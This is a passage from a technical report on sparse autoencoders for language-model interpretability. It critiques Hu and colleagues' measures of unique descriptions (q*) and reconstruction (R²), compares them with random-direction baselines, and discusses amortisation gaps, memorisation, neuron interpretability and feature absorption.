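As a counterexample, suppose that a dictionary of 36,864 entries consists of 18,432 directions, each listed twice. No nonzero activation then has a unique description, because one can always move some strength from an active entry to its copy. But the identical pairs make up less than 0.003% of the dictionary's about 679 million pairs, so they would barely affect $q^*$.

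A high score may also depend little on the particular directions in the dictionary. The overlaps of random directions in 2,304 dimensions are roughly normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1/48, or about 0.021. If every activation used 9 entries, about 99.5% of random pairs would be below the limit of 0.059, so $q^*$ would be about 0.995. With 50 active entries, $q^*$ would be about 0.37. These figures come from an independent calculation, not from Hu and colleagues' experiments. They show that $q^*$ largely measures how few entries are active.

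Random directions would not reconstruct real activations well with only nine entries, so the two scores together are much more informative than $q^*$ alone. Measured scores for neurons, published features and atoms need to be interpreted against this baseline.

### Recovering atoms with a threshold

Even if a good set of atoms exists, an SAE has to identify which ones are active. Hu and colleagues give conditions under which a threshold makes this possible. They set the decoder's matrix to $D$ and the encoder's matrix to $D^{\top}(DD^{\top})^{-1}$. If each atom has length 1 under the atomic inner product, the encoder's score for atom $k$ is

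$$z_k = \delta_k + \sum_{j\neq k}\delta_j\langle d_k,d_j\rangle_{\tilde S}$$

The first term is the atom's true strength, and the sum is interference from other active atoms.

Suppose that all active strengths are positive and lie between $\delta_{\min}$ and $\delta_{\max}$. An inactive atom has a score of at most $\varepsilon K\delta_{\max}$, since up to $K$ active atoms interfere with it. An active atom has a score of at least $\delta_{\min}-\varepsilon(K-1)\delta_{\max}$. A threshold between these two values keeps every active atom and removes every inactive one. Such a threshold exists if

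$$\delta_{\min} > \varepsilon(2K-1)\delta_{\max}$$

In their later paper, Hu and colleagues prove a version of the result for BiJumpReLU. They argue that an SAE should not favour either sign, because a direction and its opposite describe the same line equally well.

The condition on strengths is demanding. With nine active atoms and a maximum overlap of 0.03, the weakest active atom must have more than half the strength of the strongest. Directions with less overlap would relax this requirement, but the Welch bound limits how far. For 36,864 atoms in 2,304 dimensions, with nine active, the weakest would still need at least about a third of the strength of the strongest. Giving each atom its own threshold does not remove the problem, because weak atoms still have to exceed the interference from strong ones. An SAE may recover weaker atoms, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

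**The length of an atom.** An independent check of the proof reveals a problem with its assumption that each atom has length 1. Hu and colleagues derived the atomic inner product for a dictionary with as many atoms as dimensions. With more atoms than dimensions, as they note, the matrix of inner products

$$G = D^{\top}(DD^{\top})^{-1}D$$

becomes a projection of rank $H$. The diagonal of a projection adds up to its rank, so the squared lengths of the atoms average $H/|D|$, where $|D|$ is the number of atoms. In the dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, this average is 1/16, not 1.

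For the three arrows, $DD^{\top}$ is 1.5 times the identity matrix, so the atomic inner product multiplies ordinary dot products by 2/3. If the activation is $d_1$, the encoder gives scores of 2/3, −1/3 and −1/3. The theorem allows any threshold between 1/3 and 1, but at 0.5 the SAE returns only two thirds of $d_1$, and at 0.9 it returns nothing.

Dividing each score by the atom's squared length fixes the example. The scores become 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and any threshold between 0.5 and 1 returns $d_1$ exactly. Hu and colleagues make a similar correction when they measure overlaps in practice, so the error does not invalidate those measurements. But the theorem still needs a corrected encoder and overlaps calculated after rescaling. Without rescaling, overlaps look much too small. If every squared length is 1/16, even two identical directions have an overlap of only 0.0625, which is below the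 limit for eight active entries.

The theorem also states that the SAE returns the original activation exactly, but the 2026 proof does not show this. It establishes only which atoms are active and the signs of their strengths. Interference remains in the active atoms' scores. For example, if two active atoms have an overlap of 0.05 and strengths of 3 and 4, the encoder gives 3.2 and 4.15. The first version of the proof relied on these errors averaging to zero, which does not make any individual reconstruction exact.

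In this example the squared error is only about 0.25% of the activation's squared length, so the result could still support a claim of approximate reconstruction. Finding the active atoms first and then solving a small system of equations could give their exact strengths, but a standard SAE does not include this second step.

The theorem assumes the correct dictionary and shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them or that no other dictionary would work equally well. For the coloured shapes, a dictionary of the six colours and shapes and one of the nine combinations both allow exact recovery once the lengths are corrected. The proof by Peng and colleagues addresses more directly which dictionary training will find, because it compares an exact sparse dictionary with alternatives.

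In experiments across the layers of three models, Hu and colleagues started the encoder and decoder from separate random weights and did not tie them together. The two still converged towards the relationship in the theorem, which shows that training can find weights of the right form. However, the theorem prescribes the same relationship for every dictionary, so finding it does not identify a particular dictionary as the correct one.

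### What a single encoding step cannot recover

*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) seems to reach the opposite conclusion from Hu and colleagues. It proves that a standard SAE encoder cannot recover every sparse description, even when compressed sensing guarantees that they can be recovered. The amortisation gap is the difference between the encoder's answer and the best sparse description. It is called that because an SAE learns one quick rule for all inputs instead of solving a new problem for each.

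The proof uses the fact that, before the activation rule is applied, an encoder's score for each atom is the sum of contributions from all active atoms. If atom 1 is active alone with strength 3, its score must be 3. If atom 2 is then also active, atom 1's score must still be 3, so atom 2 must contribute nothing to it. The same holds for every pair, which means each atom needs a score independent of the others. An activation with $H$ numbers allows at most $H$ independent scores, so this is impossible with more than $H$ atoms.

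This interference is why a ReLU returned the Korean and dialogue arrows at half strength when both were active.

Hu and colleagues reply that the problem is the missing threshold, not the single linear step followed by a nonlinear rule. They are right that a threshold can remove unwanted entries without weakening the others, as in the earlier comparison of activation rules.

But O'Neill and colleagues' argument about strengths still applies with a threshold, because it depends only on the scores of active atoms, which JumpReLU, BiJumpReLU and TopK all leave unchanged. This extension of the proof is this report's own reasoning, since O'Neill and colleagues prove the theorem for ReLU and leave tests of JumpReLU and TopK to future work. If the activations include atoms that are active alone as well as in pairs, a single encoding step can identify the active atoms under Hu and colleagues' conditions,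 but it cannot also recover all their strengths exactly.

The two results are compatible because they concern different tasks. O'Neill and colleagues explain that their theorem is about exact recovery of every possible sparse description. Earlier positive results for autoencoders either assumed that the encoder started near the right dictionary or required only a high probability of success on typical data. An encoder that revises its answer over several steps can also avoid the limit. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) similarly states that the gap disappears only if the encoder is expressive enough and training finds the best sparse description for each activation.

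O'Neill and colleagues measured the gap on artificial data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, three active at a time. They compared an ordinary SAE with an encoder that had an extra hidden layer, scoring each by the correlation between true and recovered feature strengths. When they trained the encoders on the true strengths, the one with 1,024 hidden units scored about 0.1 higher than the SAE. The advantage was slightly larger with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions. When the methods had to learn both the dictionary and the strengths, sparse coding, which solves a separate optimisation problem for each input, scored more than 10% higher than the others.

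O'Neill and colleagues then trained three dictionaries of 16,896 entries on activations from GPT-2 Small. For 500 features from each dictionary, one copy of GPT-4o wrote an explanation and another used it to predict which texts would activate the feature. The median score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.83 for the encoder with a hidden layer and about 0.6 for both the ordinary SAE and sparse coding. They suspect that they had not trained the sparse coding method well enough.

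The result weakens the case for simple encoders, because the more powerful encoder produced features that were easier to explain. It does not show whether the language model itself can access those features, which was Bricken and colleagues' worry.

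## Scores for neurons, published features and newly trained atoms

Hu and colleagues scored neurons, published features and their own atoms with both R² and q*. Neither score means much alone, because coordinates reconstruct activations perfectly and random directions can reach a q* close to 100% when few are active.

### The 2025 comparison

For their 2025 paper, Hu and colleagues took about 20,000 names from the CounterFact dataset, such as "Danielle Darrieux" and "Windows Vista". They gave each name as a complete prompt to Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. In every layer, they recorded the activation at the name's last token, where earlier research had found that models recall facts about a subject. For the learned features, they used the Gemma Scope and Llama Scope dictionaries as published, with two dictionary sizes for each model. They trained the atoms on activations from the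 same names.

| Units | R² | q* |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 100% | 0.5% |
| Gemma Scope and Llama Scope features | 48.8% | 68.2% |
| Newly trained atoms | 99.9% | 99.85% |

These are averages over layers and models. q* is a fraction of activations and of pairs of directions, but the abstract presents the scores as shares of units, with more than 99.8% of atoms meeting the condition for unique descriptions. The atoms for Gemma 2 2B have an average q* of 99.74%, so up to 0.26% of pairs may overlap too much. Each atom belongs to 36,863 pairs, so an average atom could overlap too much with about 96 others, and every atom could break the condition even at this score.

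### Why neurons score close to zero

Neurons have an R² of 100% by construction, because the MLP computes its output as a sum of neuron directions. Their q* depends on which directions one assigns to them. Hu and colleagues (2026) describe neurons as the coordinate directions of the activation. These directions are at right angles, so their overlaps are zero and they meet the condition with any number of active entries. They would therefore score 100% on both measures, although Hu and colleagues argue that they "need not be sufficiently distinguishable from one another".

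In the experiment, Hu and colleagues used different directions: the columns of the matrix that produces the MLP's output. Each layer of Gemma 2 2B has 9,216 neurons but outputs only 2,304 numbers, so these directions have to overlap. Nearly all the neurons are also active on every token, because the smooth nonlinear functions in these models rarely return exactly zero.

With 9,216 active entries, the condition requires overlaps below 1/18,431, or about 0.00005. Random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.02, nearly 400 times that limit, and an independent calculation gives them a q* of about 0.2%. A score as low as the neurons' 0.5% was therefore almost inevitable.

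Hu and colleagues take the low score as a sign that neurons are polysemantic. Other evidence supports that conclusion, but this score adds little, because q* would be just as low if each of the 9,216 neurons had one clear meaning and all of them stayed slightly active.

A fairer test, which neither paper reports, would keep the 50 strongest neurons for each activation, set the others to zero and score the result. The q* would then be comparable with that of an SAE that uses 50 entries. R² would fall below 100%, and the size of the drop would show how well neurons work as a sparse description.

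### Published features on running text and on names

The published features had an R² of 48.8%, so they missed about half of the variance in activations on this test. The score may understate how well they reconstruct activations on ordinary text, because Gemma Scope and Llama Scope were trained on running text and the test used bare names. Hu and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this difference and say they included these dictionaries to show that reconstruction from features is unreliable in practice, not to show that their own SAEs perform better.

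The objection can be checked because the 2026 paper scores Gemma Scope on both Wikipedia text and names from Wikidata, a public database of people, places and things.

| Gemma Scope dictionary | R², text | R², names | q*, text | q*, names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, 16,000 entries | 72.2% | 72.4% | 67.9% | 70.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B, 65,000 entries | 75.5% | 76.5% | 67.4% | 69.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B, 16,000 entries | 65.6% | 67.8% | 91.9% | 92.5% |
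| Gemma 2 9B, 131,000 entries | 70.8% | 73.8% | 89.0% | 89.5% |

Names did slightly better than text, but the difference is well within the uncertainty, since the 95% intervals for R² range from about ±6 to ±17 points across the six layers tested. Bare names are therefore not enough to explain the 48.8%.

All of these R² scores are also far above 48.8%, possibly because the 2025 average includes Llama Scope. If Gemma Scope did as well on CounterFact names as on Wikidata names, Llama Scope must have averaged close to zero. The 2025 plot shows negative R² values as zero, which suggests that some dictionaries did worse than guessing the average activation every time. Scores that low would more likely come from a mismatch in the set-up, such as activations scaled differently from those used in training, than from poor features. Alternatively, Gemma Scope may have done much worse on CounterFact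 names than on Wikidata names. In either case, 48.8% is not a reliable estimate of how much learned features lose in general.

R² also depends on how varied the test activations are, because it divides the error by their spread. If the average squared error is 10 and the average squared distance from the mean is 100, R² is 90%. If the activations are more uniform and that average distance is only 20, the same error gives an R² of 50%.

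In 2026, Hu and colleagues trained ReLU SAEs for Gemma 2 2B on two datasets with the same settings. The SAEs had an R² of 75.5% when trained and scored on Wikipedia text and 87.4% when trained and scored on Wikidata names. Comparisons between dictionaries are therefore informative only when the activations are the same.

Even by the more favourable scores, Gemma Scope fails to reproduce between 24% and 34% of the variance on Wikipedia text at the sites tested. Dictionaries with four to eight times as many entries recovered only about 3 to 6 percentage points more.

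### Comparing q* with random directions

The score that random directions would get shows how much q* depends on the directions in a dictionary. The earlier calculation for 2,304 dimensions works for any number of dimensions $H$, with $1/\sqrt{H}$ as the standard deviation of the overlaps. If every activation has exactly $K$ active entries, then

$$q^*_{\text{random}} \approx P\left(|Z| < \frac{\sqrt{H}}{2K-1}\right)$$

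where $Z$ is a standard normal variable.

The TopK SAEs in the 2026 paper are a good test of this formula because they fix the number of active entries in advance.

| TopK SAE | Dimensions | $K$ | q*, random directions | q*, reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, text | 2,304 | 50 | 37.2% | 39.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B, text | 3,584 | 50 | 45.5% | 49.3% |
| Olmo-Hybrid-7B, names | 3,840 | 50 | 46.9% | 46.8% |
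| Qwen3.5-9B, text | 4,096 | 50 | 48.2% | 51.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B, text | 2,304 | 20 | 78.2% | 84.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B, text | 3,584 | 20 | 87.5% | 93.4% |

The trained dictionaries scored at most about 7 points above random directions, and one scored slightly below. The scores agree less closely for Gemma on Wikidata names, where the TopK SAEs scored 42.1% and 53.7%. Changing $K$ had a much larger effect. When Hu and colleagues reduced it from 50 to 20 for Gemma 2 2B, q* rose by about 46 points, even though R² fell from 88.7% to 79.6%.

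Training can do so little about overlaps because random directions are already close to the minimum. The Welch bound sets a minimum for the root-mean-square overlap as well as for the largest overlap. It holds for any inner product, including the atomic one, once every direction has length 1. For the 221,184 entries that Hu and colleagues used for Gemma 2 2B in 2026, the minimum root-mean-square overlap is 0.0207. The value for random directions is 0.0208, which is within about half a percent of that minimum.

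Training can still redistribute the overlaps, making most of them smaller and a few much larger. This would raise q*, because q* excludes the largest overlaps. A higher score could therefore come with more near-duplicate pairs.

Unused entries may also help explain why TopK SAEs score so much like random directions. On Wikipedia text, only 15.6% of the entries in the TopK dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B were ever active. q* is defined over pairs from the whole dictionary, so about 98% of pairs would include at least one unused entry. A loss that only measures reconstruction gives these entries no training signal, so they probably stay close to their random starting directions.

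The measured scores confirm that q* mainly reflects sparsity, adjusted for the number of dimensions. Gemma Scope offers dictionaries with different levels of sparsity for the same layer and size, so its score depends partly on which dictionary a researcher picks. Comparing R² at the same sparsity is more informative.

### How the trained atoms scored

By that standard, the newly trained atoms did very well. The 2025 SAEs used a JumpReLU and had the following average scores.

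| Model | R² | q* |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 99.92% | 99.74% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 99.93% | 99.87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.85% | 99.95% |

R² was never below 99.3% in any layer tested, and q* was never below 99.1%. Hu and colleagues left out the last two layers of Llama 3.1 8B, where unusually large activations made training fail. They report that rescaling the data largely fixes this.

They also trained ReLU SAEs on nine middle layers of Gemma 2 2B. R² fell from 96.8% in the earliest of these layers to 91.0% in the latest, and q* fell from 82.6% to 41.7%. In layer 10, the ReLU SAE left about 8.7% of the variance unexplained, compared with 0.08% for the JumpReLU SAE. Because the two networks differ mainly in their activation rule, this large gap supports the argument that a threshold helps separate active entries from interference.

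The loss function complicates the comparison. Hu and colleagues penalise the sum of the strengths but describe no limit on the lengths of the decoder's directions. Without a limit, an SAE can halve the penalty by halving every strength and threshold and doubling the length of every direction, which changes neither the reconstruction nor the number of active entries. Bricken and colleagues prevented this by fixing each direction's length. If lengths are not limited, the penalty may do little to push a ReLU SAE to switch entries off completely, so the ReLU results may understate what that design can do.

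The same loophole could also explain a result that Hu and colleagues consider evidence of natural sparsity. Their learning curves were almost identical for penalty weights of 0.01, 0.1 and 1, and they concluded that the good reconstruction reflects the activations and not careful tuning. If an SAE can avoid most of the penalty by rescaling, changing the penalty weight might have little effect whatever the data.

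In 2026, Hu and colleagues benchmarked more designs on more models. They added Qwen3.5-9B from Alibaba, Olmo-Hybrid-7B from the Allen Institute for AI, and two image generators, Stable Diffusion v1.5 and FLUX.2-klein-9B. Each language model dictionary had between 215,000 and 223,000 entries and was trained on 300,000 activations from one layer. The table gives R² first and q* second, averaged over the layers or image-generation steps tested.

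| Model and data | ReLU | TopK, $K=50$ | JumpReLU | BiJumpReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, text | 75.5 / 85.6 | 88.7 / 39.3 | 94.9 / 98.4 | 97.3 / 99.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B, text | 74.3 / 89.5 | 87.4 / 49.3 | 93.4 / 97.9 | 96.8 / 99.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, text | 77.4 / 82.8 | 87.1 / 51.1 | 94.5 / 82.7 | 95.7 / 99.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B, names | 87.4 / 84.8 | 92.2 / 42.1 | 93.8 / 97.0 | 95.2 / 98.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B, names | 86.7 / 86.2 | 90.6 / 53.7 | 92.5 / 93.7 | 96.9 / 99.1 |
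| Olmo-Hybrid-7B, names | 80.0 / 79.0 | 86.2 / 46.8 | 90.3 / 90.0 | 96.6 / 98.6 |
| Stable Diffusion, images | 63.8 / 72.9 | 81.0 / 29.7 | 75.2 / 82.9 | 85.5 / 98.5 |
| FLUX.2, images | 80.6 / 81.8 | 88.3 / 41.6 | 87.4 / 64.1 | 96.0 / 98.5 |

The BiJumpReLU SAEs had the highest average on both measures in every row. Sparsity alone does not explain their advantage. On Wikipedia text, the TopK SAE for Gemma 2 2B with 20 active entries had an R² of 79.6% and a q* of 84.9%, while the BiJumpReLU SAE had 97.3% and 99.8%. If the BiJumpReLU directions overlap about as much as random ones, a q* of 99.8% implies that almost all activations use no more than about eight entries. The BiJumpReLU SAE would then reconstruct activations much better than the TopK SAE with fewer than half as many active entries.

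The results also help separate the effect of thresholds from that of allowing negative strengths. *AbsTopK*, which introduced one of the other designs in the benchmark, argues that SAEs without negative strengths split opposites such as male and female into separate entries. Its SAE keeps the $K$ scores with the largest magnitudes, whatever their sign. For Gemma 2 2B on Wikipedia text, this gave an R² of 88.1% and a q* of 39.1%, almost the same as TopK. Allowing both signs therefore made little difference when the number of active entries was fixed. With thresholds, it raised R² by 1 to 6 points on the language models and by 9 to 10 points on the image generators.

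These gaps may partly reflect how well the training settings suited each design, and better-trained JumpReLU and TopK SAEs might narrow them. Hu and colleagues used one set of core settings for all models and did not tune them for individual layers. JumpReLU SAEs are known to be difficult to train. *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*, a post about adding Anthropic's method to a public SAE library, recommends the method to readers who have "given up on training JumpReLU SAEs". TopK SAEs usually have an extra training step that keeps most entries in use, but Hu and colleagues trained theirs on reconstruction error alone.

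The faithfulness scores are lower than in 2025. For Stable Diffusion, the average of 85.5% has a 95% interval of about ±21 points because it covers only three steps. Hu and colleagues define an ideal atom as one that scores 100% on both measures, and the 2026 dictionaries come closer to that on q* than on R².

### Reusable units or stored examples

In their lay summary, Hu and colleagues call atoms "much more accurate". They can only be comparing atoms with learned features, since neurons already rebuild activations perfectly. The comparison is also uneven because the atoms, unlike Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, were trained on the names used for scoring. Some of the atoms' advantage could come from memorising those names.

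The 2025 dictionary for Gemma 2 2B has enough entries to store each of the roughly 20,000 names separately. Hu and colleagues give its size as 4×, where 1× is 9,216 entries, so it has 36,864 entries. Atom numbers in their examples go as high as 36,035, which is consistent with that size.

The later dictionaries have less room. The following figures are for Gemma 2 2B.

| Data | Activations per layer | Entries | Entries per activation | R² | q* |
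|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact names, 2025 | 20,000 | 36,864 | 1.8 | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| HowNet terms, 2026 | 123,000 | 147,456 | 1.2 | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| Wikipedia text, 2026 | 300,000 | 221,184 | 0.74 | 97.3% | 99.8% |
| Wikidata names, 2026 | 300,000 | 221,184 | 0.74 | 95.2% | 98.3% |

R² is lower where there are fewer entries per activation. The datasets and training methods also differ, so the table cannot show that the ratio caused the decline. The HowNet result suggests that it might have, because Hu and colleagues chose the smallest dictionary that would bring both scores above 99%, and it still had more entries than there were terms to describe. But they used one size for all layers, so the most difficult layer may have determined that size.

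In 2025, Hu and colleagues directly tested how R² depends on dictionary size and the amount of training data. They varied both while training JumpReLU SAEs on first-layer activations from Gemma 2 2B for Wikidata names. R² was high only when the dictionary exceeded a critical size, which depended on the amount of data. They reason that more data contain more fundamental units and therefore require a larger dictionary. On this view, Gemma Scope has a low R² because its dictionaries are too small for the huge range of text they were trained on, so they capture only the most dominant structures.

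A dictionary would need to grow with the data whether it contained reusable units or stored examples, but the rate would differ. With reusable units, growth should slow as data accumulate, much as a reader meets fewer new words in an author's tenth book than in the first. With stored examples, the dictionary would have to grow in proportion to the data. If it always needed 0.74 entries per activation, a billion tokens of text would require 740 million entries, far too many to be a useful list of basic units.

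A held-out test would distinguish between the explanations more directly. For example, a dictionary could be trained on 15,000 of the CounterFact names and scored on the other 5,000. Neither atoms paper reports such a test. The 2026 paper describes stopping training early for the BiJumpReLU SAEs, but the decision depends on the training loss, so it does not guard against memorisation as a held-out set would.

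**Evidence against memorisation.** In 2025, the ReLU SAEs had the same data and the same number of entries as the JumpReLU SAEs but scored much lower. Hu and colleagues also tried ReLU dictionaries from 4× to 7× in layer 10 of Gemma 2 2B, and R² fell slightly as the size increased, from 91.8% to 91.4%. Extra entries therefore do not guarantee a high score. But a ReLU SAE also has trouble returning the right strengths, which would make it bad at both storing examples and finding reusable units. Its low score therefore does not show which of these the JumpReLU SAEs were doing.

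Another reply is that the results do not depend on names. In 2025, SAEs trained on activations from Wikipedia text had an R² of 99.84%, and those trained on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, had 99.86%, close to the 99.89% for Wikidata names. This shows that the method works on different kinds of data, but Hu and colleagues kept the dictionary size and the amount of data the same, so each dictionary had as much room to memorise as the one for names. Their 2026 result on Wikipedia text, which used fewer dictionary entries per activation, left 2.75% of the variance unexplained, about 17 times the 0.16% left in 2025.

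The number of active entries is better evidence. A pure list of stored examples would need one active entry per activation, but the 2025 SAEs used 8 to 10 on average. An independent calculation suggests that an average entry would be active for only 4 or 5 names, given 20,000 names, about 8.3 active entries per name and 36,864 entries in total.

Hu and colleagues' examples fit this estimate. They list 34 atoms that respond to Beijing across six layers of Gemma 2 2B. Of these, 26 respond to five names or fewer, including two that respond only to Beijing. A few are much broader, such as one that responds to eight Chinese cities and another that responds to about 30 names, nearly all of them cities. The dictionary seems to contain some widely reusable units and many that cover only a handful of training examples.

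The 2026 dictionaries provide the strongest evidence that the atoms are more than stored examples. For Gemma 2 2B on Wikidata names, the BiJumpReLU SAEs used on average 57% of their entries, or about 126,000. Even if each of these entries stored one complete activation, they could cover only 42% of the 300,000 names, yet R² was 95.2%. Most names must therefore share entries with others.

This sharing still requires a large dictionary. The TopK SAEs for the same data reached an R² of 92.2% with only 8% of their entries, or about 18,000. The BiJumpReLU SAEs used seven times as many entries and gained 3 points of R² and a much higher q*. Their improvement thus comes partly from using more dictionary entries so that fewer are active at once. Taken to the extreme, this approach would give every activation its own entry.

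## What units respond to across different texts

R² and q* do not depend on what the texts that activate a unit have in common, so researchers have to read those texts to find out whether the unit has a single meaning.

### How researchers label a unit

To find what a unit responds to, researchers usually run a large amount of text through the model, record where the unit is active, and look for what the active passages have in common. A person or a language model then writes a label describing it. A second model can test the label by using it to predict the unit's activity on other text, as O'Neill and colleagues did with GPT-4o. Researchers disagree about how far to trust these automated scores, and *AbsTopK* leaves them out of its evaluation for that reason.

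Looking only at a neuron's strongest activations can be misleading. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in an early layer of a small model that responds to many unrelated phrases, including "prime factors". In a sample of 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on the same fragment of German words beginning with "Schönhe". Someone who read only those 20 examples would have taken it for a neuron that detects German words.

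Random samples avoid this problem but can miss rare meanings. If 5% of a unit's activations have a second, unrelated meaning, ten random examples will contain none of them about 60% of the time.

A label can also fit the test data but not the unit. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that seemed to detect the titles of scientific papers. It had an F1 above 0.95, where

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

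Precision, $P$, is the share of the neuron's activations that are on titles, and recall, $R$, is the share of titles on which it is active. In the full text, less than half of the neuron's activations were on titles, and the rest were on section headings.

A made-up example shows how both results can be true. Suppose a text has 1,000 title tokens and a million other tokens, and the neuron is active on every title token and on 0.2% of the others. A test with 1,000 tokens of each kind would include about two false positives, for an F1 of 0.999. In the whole text, 2,000 of the neuron's 3,000 activations would be false positives.

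### Neurons in early and middle layers

In the largest early survey of this kind, Gurnee and colleagues studied over 100 features, such as a text's language or a person's occupation, in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each feature they trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the feature from the activations of at most $k$ neurons in the model. With $k = 1$, this method identifies the single most informative neuron.

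Researchers looked for neurons in early layers that respond to 21 compound terms such as "social security", whose meaning differs from that of the separate words. Many single neurons distinguished a term almost perfectly from phrases that contained only one of its words. But on a much wider range of text, the same neurons responded to a huge variety of other phrases, some of which activated a neuron more strongly than "social security" did.

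A language model can identify a term by combining neurons that also respond to other phrases. Three neurons in one layer all responded to "social security" but had few other phrases in common, so their total activity separated the term almost perfectly from everything else. Gurnee and colleagues believed this was the first example of superposition among neurons in a real language model.

Middle layers had neurons that seemed dedicated to one kind of context. One was active on French text, and another on the word "return" in the programming language Go but not in other programming languages. But many code neurons were inactive in comments, and the French neuron also responded to French names in English text. Gurnee and colleagues thought the neurons were probably monosemantic but said this was extremely hard to prove, because it would require defining "French" and searching billions of tokens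 for rare exceptions.

A feature that requires several neurons isn't necessarily in superposition. A model could represent living female soccer players with three clear neurons, one for being alive, one for being female and one for soccer. A probe would do badly with one of these neurons and well with all three, as with "social security". Looking at what else activates each neuron distinguishes the two cases.

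Larger models used fewer neurons per feature on average, but not for every feature. For example, a small model might have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a larger one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and shouting on the internet. The larger model would then need more neurons to represent "all capitals", even though each neuron would have a clearer meaning.

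These results may not apply to current models, whose MLPs have a different design. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) suggests that newer "gated" MLPs may represent more features while keeping few neurons active.

### Are learned features easier to interpret than neurons?

The best-known direct comparison favours learned features. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which presents Anthropic's 2024 work on Claude 3 Sonnet, compared 100 random SAE features with 100 random neurons. Claude 3 Opus wrote an explanation of each unit and used it to predict the unit's activity on held-out text. The features were significantly more interpretable on average. The researchers also examined 50 units of each kind themselves and found that the neurons typically responded to several unrelated contexts.

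Groups of neurons do better than single neurons. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) breaks MLP activations down, without labels, into groups of neurons that are active together. These groups performed about as well as SAEs on interpretability benchmarks. The same neuron often belonged to several groups, which helps explain why a neuron can be hard to interpret on its own.

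Some learned features correspond to single neurons. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) studied 13 public transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP's output from its input. They counted a feature as a match if both its encoder and its decoder had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with those of one neuron. This threshold allows an angle of up to about 45 degrees, but random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically overlap by only about 0.02, so chance cannot explain the matches. Matching features made up a substantial fraction of the active features in late layers.

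An average over random neurons can therefore hide many neurons that are as good as learned features, especially in late layers. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* recommends comparing every new dictionary method with neurons. It also acknowledges that a reasonably complete circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, so researchers would need to group and describe them better.

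### When a specific feature replaces a general one

A learned feature can also fail to activate on texts that fit its label, which is hard to notice from the texts that do activate it. Suppose an SAE has a feature that activates on "small", "snake" and "seven". A researcher labels it "starts with S", and every example fits. But the feature doesn't activate on "short", because another feature, for the word "short", also carries the information about its first letter. *A is for Absorption* (2024) named this problem feature absorption.

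A simplified example shows why training encourages it. Let $s$ be the direction for starting with S, and $w$ the direction for everything else about "short". The two are at right angles and have length 1. The activation for "short" is $s + w$, and for other S words it is $s$.

| | Separate entries | Absorbed |
|---|---|---|
| Directions in the dictionary | $s$ and $w$ | $s$ and $(s+w)/\sqrt{2}$ |
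| Strengths on other S words | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Strengths on "short" | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1.41 |
| Squared error | 0 | 0 |

Absorption reduces the number of active entries on "short" from two to one and the sum of their strengths from 2 to 1.41, so it lowers either sparsity penalty. An ordinary ReLU encoder can produce these strengths exactly. It computes the first entry's strength as $s - w$, which is 1 for other S words and 0 for "short", and the second's as $\sqrt{2}\,w$, which is 0 for other S words and 1.41 for "short".

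Neither of Hu and colleagues' scores would detect the problem here. Both dictionaries have an R² of 1, and both have a q* of 1 because the atomic inner product makes any two independent directions in a plane perpendicular. The entry labelled "starts with S" still misses a word that starts with S, even though every activation has a unique description.

Researchers test for absorption using the first letters of words because the right answer is always known. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, uses the following procedure.

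1. Train a linear probe on the model's activations to find the direction that represents a given first letter.
2. Find the learned feature that best predicts the letter on its own.
3. Add further features as long as each one raises F1 by more than a set amount, usually 0.03. This allows for cases where the SAE has split the letter into, say, capital and lower-case versions.
4. On new words, look for cases where these main features fail to account for the probe's direction and other features make up the difference.

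*A is for Absorption* applied an earlier version of the test to Gemma Scope. Features from some SAEs identified first letters much better than features from others, but none matched a linear probe trained on the same activations. The activations therefore contained first-letter information that no single learned feature fully captured. The cleanest features came from SAEs with roughly 25 to 100 active entries. Adjusting the size and sparsity of the dictionary reduced absorption but did not eliminate it.

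Absorption rates from different papers are hard to compare because the papers measure absorption differently. The 2024 test counted a case only if switching off the absorbing feature changed the model's spelling answers, which restricted the test to early and middle layers. *SAEBench* dropped this requirement. *Tree SAE* (2026) counts a feature as representing a letter if its F1 is above 0.4. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) averages only over letters whose linear probe has an F1 above 0.6 and extends the test from letters to families of related concepts.

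Absorption also makes features sensitive to small changes in wording. When "a small delay" becomes "a short delay", the adjective still starts with S and means nearly the same thing, but the "starts with S" feature stops activating. Similarly, an auditor relying on a feature for threats could miss a threat of a kind that a more specific feature had absorbed. Reading only the texts that activate the feature would not reveal this gap, so the auditor would also have to check whether it activates on texts where it should.

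### Does a higher q* go with clearer meanings?

Hu and colleagues argue that unique descriptions are necessary for clear meanings, and Hu and colleagues tested the connection in 2026. They took ten random units from each layer or image-generation step of each dictionary and up to ten inputs that activated each unit. The score was the share of these inputs that fitted into one coherent group:

$$\text{monosemanticity} = \frac{\text{size of the largest coherent group}}{\text{number of inputs examined}}$$

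A language model did the grouping for text, and a person checked its answers. For images, people did all the grouping. The comparison covered five SAE designs on eight combinations of model and dataset, giving 40 dictionary averages. The rank correlation between q* and monosemanticity was 0.71, and within individual models it ranged from 0.37 to 0.93.
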